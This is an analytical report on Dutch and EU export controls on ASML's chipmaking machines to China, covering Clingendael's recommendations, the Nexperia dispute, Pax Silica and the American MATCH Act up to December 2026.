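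Okano-Heijmans credited the United States with a large part in making the Dutch aware of security risks, first with questions about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2018 and then over ASML's machines. Two months earlier, she and her co-authors had written more sharply that Washington "unilaterally pushed its two allies to follow suit". Both descriptions may be right, since a government can learn about a risk from an ally that is also pressing it to act. But the milder one leaves out what the United States could do if the Dutch refused, which the American rule of October 2023 had made clear.

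The European Commission pushed the Netherlands to take investment screening and economic coercion more seriously, and gave The Hague a justification for tougher policies that both Beijing and Dutch companies could recognise. The EU described China as a partner, a competitor and a rival. According to Okano-Heijmans, this allowed the Dutch government to defend its export controls on national security grounds while it continued to expand trade with China. The description was politically useful, but it could justify almost any policy, so it did not answer van der Putten's question about which Dutch security interest the machines threatened.

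The EU's economic security strategy of June 2023 has three parts, protect, promote and partner, and Okano-Heijmans found the chip sector important in all of them. The export controls on ASML's most advanced machines and some older ones fall under "protect". Under "promote" she placed Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion investment in the chip industry around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters. The Dutch government's National Technology Strategy of January 2024 also prioritised ten technologies, including semiconductors. Her examples of partnership were broader, such as closer engagement with India and Indonesia, and none concerned export controls on chip equipment.

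She doubted that the next Dutch government would pay for the second part. The coalition agreement that four parties reached in May 2024 stressed resilience and less dependence on China for critical raw materials, but it also included lasting cuts to research, innovation and the civil service. Okano-Heijmans warned that these cuts could make Dutch companies less competitive and leave the government less able to run an economic security policy. One of the stated reasons for the export controls is to preserve a technological lead. Restricting sales may slow a competitor, but it cannot preserve that lead if the Netherlands spends less on the research behind it.

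### Schreinemacher's defence of the national power

The main objection to a larger European role was that the decision belonged to national governments. Schreinemacher raised it in March 2023, when the Commission's vice-president for trade, Valdis Dombrovskis, called for an EU approach. "It is a national competence," she replied, using the EU's term for a legal power. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that she also pointed to the Dutch economic interests involved.

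Yet that same week Dombrovskis said the Dutch themselves were interested in bringing the decision to the EU level (Liboreiro, 2023, *Dutch curb on microchip tech exports for China could become EU-wide*). The two statements can be reconciled. In her letter to parliament, Schreinemacher promised to give the national list as strong a place as possible in the EU. She wanted other governments to support the Dutch list and possibly copy it, but she wanted the Dutch government to keep the right to decide what was on it and who got a licence.

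The power is also less purely national than her reply suggests. The Netherlands drew up its list under an EU regulation. The legal study *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures* treats the Dutch control as a unilateral trade measure that the government took at the request of the United States. The EU normally acts for its members on trade but not on national security, so neither side could settle the argument simply by citing the treaties.

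### The Dutch reaction to the American rule of October 2023

The Tweede Kamer questioned Schreinemacher on 24 October 2023, after the United States claimed control over older ASML machines with any American content. Mustafa Amhaouch of the Christian Democratic CDA complained that the Americans were changing the rules during the match, and that what happened to a Dutch manufacturer today could happen to a German one tomorrow. Alexander Hammelburg of the liberal party D66 said the Americans were taking away Dutch strategic autonomy.

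Schreinemacher answered that the United States was free to act on its own security analysis. Washington had told her about the measures in outline, and she expected them to affect only a few models and destinations. According to the Tweede Kamer record, she refused to say whether she had objected, because she did not make diplomatic conversations public. Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers question new US export restrictions on ASML chip machine* (2023) reported that the cabinet was "not opposed" to the rule, which is slightly more definite than what she said in the record.

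She agreed, however, that the matter needed a "much more European" approach. She had already discussed it with Dombrovskis and his fellow commissioner Thierry Breton, and promised to raise it with Rutte so they could press for it together in Europe. A year earlier she had warned that a common European basket might lead the EU to give DUV away. She now presented coordination as clearly better than acting alone, but within the existing division of powers, because other member states did not want to hand theirs to the Commission. In 2022 she had also allowed that American motives might be economic, but she now told Volt's Marieke Koekkoek that nothing in the talks pointed to that.

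Volt wanted the EU to use its new Anti-Coercion Instrument, which was about to take effect. It lets the EU respond when another country uses trade or investment measures to coerce a member state, first through talks and then, if those fail, through countermeasures such as tariffs. Dassen (2023), in *Motie van het lid Dassen*, asked the government to invoke it in Brussels. He then softened the motion so that ministers would only have to raise the option and report back. The house rejected the softened version on 26 October, as *Stemming motie Europese top van 26 en 27 oktober 2023* (Tweede Kamer, 2023) records. D66 and the CDA, whose members had attacked the American rule two days before, voted against it.

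Schreinemacher had argued that the rule was not economic coercion and that she would not want to use the instrument anyway, because dialogue with the Americans mattered more. In IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, van der Putten replied that the United States was now making a decision that belonged to the Dutch government, and that the EU should change the instrument if it did not cover such a case. Van der Lugt feared that other countries would see the Netherlands as an unreliable trading partner if it did nothing.

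The American rule did not order the Dutch government to do anything, which supports Schreinemacher. But it exempted countries with an equivalent control, which gave The Hague a strong reason to adopt one, as it did in September 2024. That is closer to the pressure van der Putten had in mind. The political obstacle was greater than the legal one. Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told IO+ that ASML's troubles were a big story only in the Netherlands and that the United States was too important an ally for such a step. He said the Dutch had sought a European debate in Berlin and Paris in 2022, but other member states were not eager for one, and France wanted exports to remain a national matter.

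### The Commission's White Paper and the Dutch reply

In January 2024 the Commission published a White Paper on export controls as part of its work on economic security. The Commission warned that differing national lists could leave gaps for exporters to exploit, and that individual member states could face pressure without EU support. It proposed a forum for political coordination, earlier consultation on national lists and an earlier review of the dual-use regulation. It also looked for a way to add items to the common EU list when all 27 members agreed but a country such as Russia blocked them in an international regime.

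The Dutch cabinet welcomed much of this. Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Exportcontrole*, was willing to explore letting the Commission amend the common list in such cases, provided every member state agreed. He also supported the forum, but wanted the Council, where national governments sit, to lead it instead of the Commission. He held the Commission to a promise in the 2023 strategy that its proposals would not transfer any powers. The Dutch government's ministry note, *Kabinetsappreciatie Witboek over exportcontrole* (2024), found that the parliamentary parties that responded mostly supported better coordination. Members of the VVD, the party of Rutte and Schreinemacher, told the cabinet they were glad it would guard national powers, according to the Tweede Kamer (2024).

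Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors considered an EU mandate over export controls highly unlikely and designed their coalition to work without one. The objection about national powers therefore applies less to her than to van der Lugt, who told IO+ that the American restriction was a trade matter and so one for the EU. A voluntary arrangement still needs willing governments, and larger member states were among the least willing. In a policy brief on the ASML case, Bora and Rueda (2025) still described their resistance as a major obstacle to a common policy.

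## What became of the recommendations, 2023–2026

In 2023 the Dutch found little European interest in ASML's troubles. In Brussels in 2026, France and Germany backed the Dutch government against an American bill that would restrict the company's sales to China. Papers published by Clingendael had called for such European support since 2022, but there is no evidence that they helped bring it about.

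### Who responded to the analysis

No Dutch minister is known to have replied in public to Korteweg's 2023 chapter or to the 2024 report on quantum technology. Members of parliament twice questioned the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, about the American bill in the first half of 2026. Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, discussed the bill's consequences for ASML without mentioning the institute, and Sjoerdsma (2026) did not mention it in June either. He said that the Netherlands sought agreement on export controls with as many countries as possible, which resembles Korteweg's position. But even before Korteweg's chapter came out, Schreinemacher had wanted other governments to support the Dutch list, so the resemblance does not show that the chapter influenced Sjoerdsma.

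Academic work on the ASML case has drawn on the 2024 report, for instance in discussing how a choke point exposes its owner to foreign pressure. The clearest sign of official interest came in 2025, when the Ministry of Economic Affairs, already one of the institute's larger funders, commissioned Clingendael to study how Dutch companies deal with economic security. The ministry evidently valued the institute's research, but the commission does not show that it followed the institute's advice on export controls.

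### What companies and officials know

Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp (2025), in *How Dutch companies deal with economic security*, surveyed firms in sensitive technologies and vital services between May and July 2025. Ninety companies began the questionnaire and 67 finished it. About one in eight worked in semiconductors. No more than a third of the companies knew any one government instrument or agency, such as the investment screening bureau or the economic security desk for entrepreneurs, and a third knew none of them.

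Of the companies surveyed, 54% knew the term "economic security", compared with 99% in the Japanese survey that inspired the Dutch one. After reading the ministry's definition, 87% saw such risks to their own business. While 61% considered their supply chains vulnerable, only 38% had done anything about it. Three-quarters said a change in the law had prompted them to look for information. The survey report suggests that chip companies knew the subject better than most because they had dealt with export controls for years.

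The paper acknowledged that it could not establish how representative its sample was. Companies were recruited partly through trade associations, so those already interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, and ignorance of the instruments may be more common than the survey found. The paper also recommended repeating the survey every year.

Korteweg had wanted more expertise inside the government, and an episode in June 2026 illustrates the need for it. The United States accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China in breach of export controls, and ASML denied it. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, noted that nobody had published evidence for the claim. Without intelligence of its own, the Dutch government would have had to take either Washington's word or ASML's.

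### The 2025 and 2026 chapters, and Nexperia

Clingendael also wrote the Dutch chapters for two reports by the European Think Tank Network on China, which compares how European countries deal with China. The first appeared in Clingendael's *Quest for Strategic Autonomy* (2025). It described American pressure on the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and Chinese pressure to continue them. By June 2025 the second Trump administration had made the Dutch uneasy about relying on American military protection, and the chapter reported that the Netherlands wanted to reduce critical dependencies on the United States as well as China. It advised strengthening Dutch policy through international cooperation, above all within the EU.

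A chapter in Clingendael's *Fragmented Europe* (2026) compared ASML with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker. In 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia because it feared dependence and the leakage of technology and knowledge. China then blocked exports of the company's chips, and carmakers around the world ran short of them within weeks.

The chapter called the two cases fundamentally different. With ASML, the Dutch government restricts machines that a Dutch company sells to China, and China has no equivalent supplier. With Nexperia, the government acted against a Chinese owner inside the Netherlands but could not stop Beijing from holding back the chips. In both cases, according to Clingendael, decisions in The Hague and Beijing exposed choke points and disturbed supply chains well beyond the two countries. In ASML's case, decisions in Washington did so too.

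The comparison shows the limits of the bargaining power that a choke point gives. In 2023, Okano-Heijmans thought a very harsh Chinese response was less likely. That response came two years later, over a different company, when the Dutch government acted directly against its Chinese owner.

### Pax Silica and the small group of countries

Pax Silica is the closest equivalent to the small group of countries that Korteweg had proposed. The United States launched the alliance in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on China. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. According to Gore-Langton, Sjoerdsma said it was crucial to join together with European partners.

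Pax Silica's membership overlaps with Korteweg's list, and the joint signature followed the kind of European coordination he favoured. But its purpose is to secure supplies, and joining it did not give the Netherlands a forum where several governments settle export controls together. Pax Silica also looks rather like the American-inspired bloc that Korteweg had warned would complicate relations with Beijing.

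The declaration did not end the bilateral pressure. Sjoerdsma signed it during a trip to Washington whose main purpose was to argue against the MATCH Act. The cabinet hoped that being a reliable partner on technological security would help it convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. A week earlier, Sjoerdsma had told parliament that the Netherlands discussed export controls with other technology-producing countries bilaterally and through bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Korteweg had considered unusable for this purpose.

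### ASML's sales to China and Korteweg's predictions

Korteweg was right that more restrictions would follow within a few years. The Dutch government extended its controls in September 2024 and again in 2025, and Congress then took up a much broader measure.

China remained a large customer of ASML despite the controls. It accounted for 14% of the company's revenue in 2022. According to a parliamentary question by Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, it accounted for 33% in 2025, and ASML expected about 20% in 2026. Chinese buyers could still order machines that the rules did not cover or for which ASML obtained a licence, and some may have bought early because they feared further limits. The American bill refers to the risk that China will "further stockpile" equipment.

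The fall in 2026 is partly due to growth elsewhere. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion, driven by demand for AI, and a net profit of €5 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. A company this profitable could probably absorb a loss of Chinese sales better than van der Lugt and van der Putten feared in 2022, though the loss would still be large.

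Korteweg's prediction that replacing ASML's machines would become a national obsession in China is harder to judge. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), published by Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, includes a statement by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations that China could not make advanced chips without American and allied tools. McGuire supported tougher controls, which work only if this is true, so he had reason to stress it. But if he was right, China had not yet produced a substitute for immersion machines after three years of Dutch controls, whatever effort Beijing had put into one.

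### What the MATCH Act would require

Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets a timetable for aligning allies' export controls with American ones. American officials would have 60 days to list the most important equipment and Chinese plants. They would immediately start talks with every allied country that makes such equipment and ask its government for two things.

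The first would require a licence to export the listed equipment to anywhere in China, and officials would normally refuse applications. The second would apply the same policy to servicing and a much wider range of goods at plants that make advanced chips or have ties to companies such as SMIC and Huawei. The same rules would apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

If an ally had not adopted both within 150 days, the United States would have to impose the restrictions itself on exports from that country. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was already taking verifiable steps, for a maximum of 240 days. If the ally complied later, the United States could lift its controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days if the ally weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

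The list must include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay. The bill also covers equipment made abroad if it has any controlled American content or contains chips that American technology presumably helped to make. It defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to send an NXT:1980i to a Chinese-owned plant that makes older kinds of chips. The minister may grant the licence, and the American rule of October 2023 does not apply because the plant does not make advanced chips. Under the MATCH Act, the Dutch government would be expected to refuse such licences. If it kept the discretion to grant them, the United States would block the sale. Plants already operating in China under foreign owners, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt.

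The bill would remove the discretion that the Netherlands kept in 2024, because it prescribes how each licence is decided as well as which machines are listed. Korteweg had expected American officials to press their views on individual licences, but under the bill they would have little need to do so.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to wtfvote.us (*MATCH Act*). Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* described a narrower text that still restricted ASML's immersion machines throughout China. The Senate has its own version.

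### The argument over the bill

The sponsors think the Dutch and Japanese controls came too late and covered too little. Senator Pete Ricketts, who introduced the Senate version with Democrat Andy Kim, argued that restrictions on named companies do not work because Beijing gets around them with front companies. This is the best argument for covering the whole country, since a machine sold to a harmless-looking buyer can end up in a plant that makes advanced chips, and an official in The Hague who judges each application separately may have no way of knowing. China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, which gives the sponsors another reason to doubt that the existing controls work, although the figure does not show how many machines went to advanced plants.

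Ricketts also complained that American rules were stricter than those of allies and put American companies last. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supported the bill, accused foreign suppliers of filling orders that American firms had to refuse. In 2022 van der Lugt and van der Putten had made the opposite complaint, that American rules burdened European firms more. Both sides therefore have a commercial interest in how the rules divide the Chinese market, so it is hard to treat the dispute as one about security alone.

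The sponsors' aims also go beyond advanced chips. Baumgartner's office warned that older Chinese-made chips were already widespread in American weapons systems and infrastructure, and said the ban would cover equipment for older chips too. Someone could accept the military case for denying China the most advanced chips and still think this goes too far.

The Dutch government objected mainly to the United States claiming the right to regulate exports from the Netherlands. Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma stated that the government considered every country responsible for its own export controls and had raised its objections with both Congress and the administration. The prime minister and two other ministers repeated these objections during the Dutch royal couple's visit to the United States. Sjoerdsma described Dutch policy as "surgical" and said it was meant to prevent undesirable end use and the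 spread of weapons. He left out technological leadership, which Schreinemacher had openly named as an aim in 2023. Mentioning it would have been awkward while resisting a bill that American senators defended partly as help for their own industry. Sjoerdsma said only that the Netherlands shared its partners' security concerns "in general terms", which left Van der Putten's earlier question unanswered.

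The servicing rules also worried the Dutch. Hoogeveen asked whether a ban on maintaining machines that ASML had already sold would force the company to break its contracts. Sjoerdsma replied that this would depend on the detailed regulations and any exceptions. Gore-Langton compared the possible effect to the Nexperia shortages, because plants that cannot maintain their machines may stop producing. ASML could also face trouble from China, which has adopted a decree that allows it to act against foreign organisations that help carry out another country's extraterritorial laws. In June, Sjoerdsma refused to speculate about Chinese countermeasures.

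Estimates of the damage vary with their assumptions. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad calculated that the affected machines made up about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue in 2026. ASML expected the same share from China as a whole, so the figure seems to assume that the company would lose all its business there. Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that this could happen. Under the original text, however, ASML could still supply the exempt foreign-owned plants.

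### European support for the Dutch position

The Dutch government hardened its language in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU.

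Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in highlighting a quarrel between Western allies, but Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) also reported the Commission's opposition. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He called the EU's existing controls effective and said there was "no leakage", which the bill's sponsors would dispute. Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined the meeting by video link.

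Korteweg had advised the Dutch to win over Germany, which has an obvious interest because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the American measures would hit European technology companies disproportionately. The American bill, the MATCH Act, probably did more than any Dutch argument to change minds. It is addressed to every allied country that makes the relevant equipment or components, so the American demand that, in van Veen's account, had isolated the Netherlands now reaches other EU member states too.

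This supported the Dutch right to decide without changing the division of powers. Sjoerdsma described the EU's dual-use regulation as the leading legal framework but insisted that each country ultimately decides which controls its security requires. In June he also declined to say whether the EU might use any of its instruments against the bill, much as Schreinemacher had rejected the Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023. The governments that met in November had agreed only on what they did not want, unlike the coalition Okano-Heijmans had proposed.

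The American sponsors of the MATCH Act hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten, beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, called the proposal "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that week, arguing that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

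On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills to the defence package. The main one would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders were expected to release the package within days. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten was by then preparing to appeal to Congress directly.
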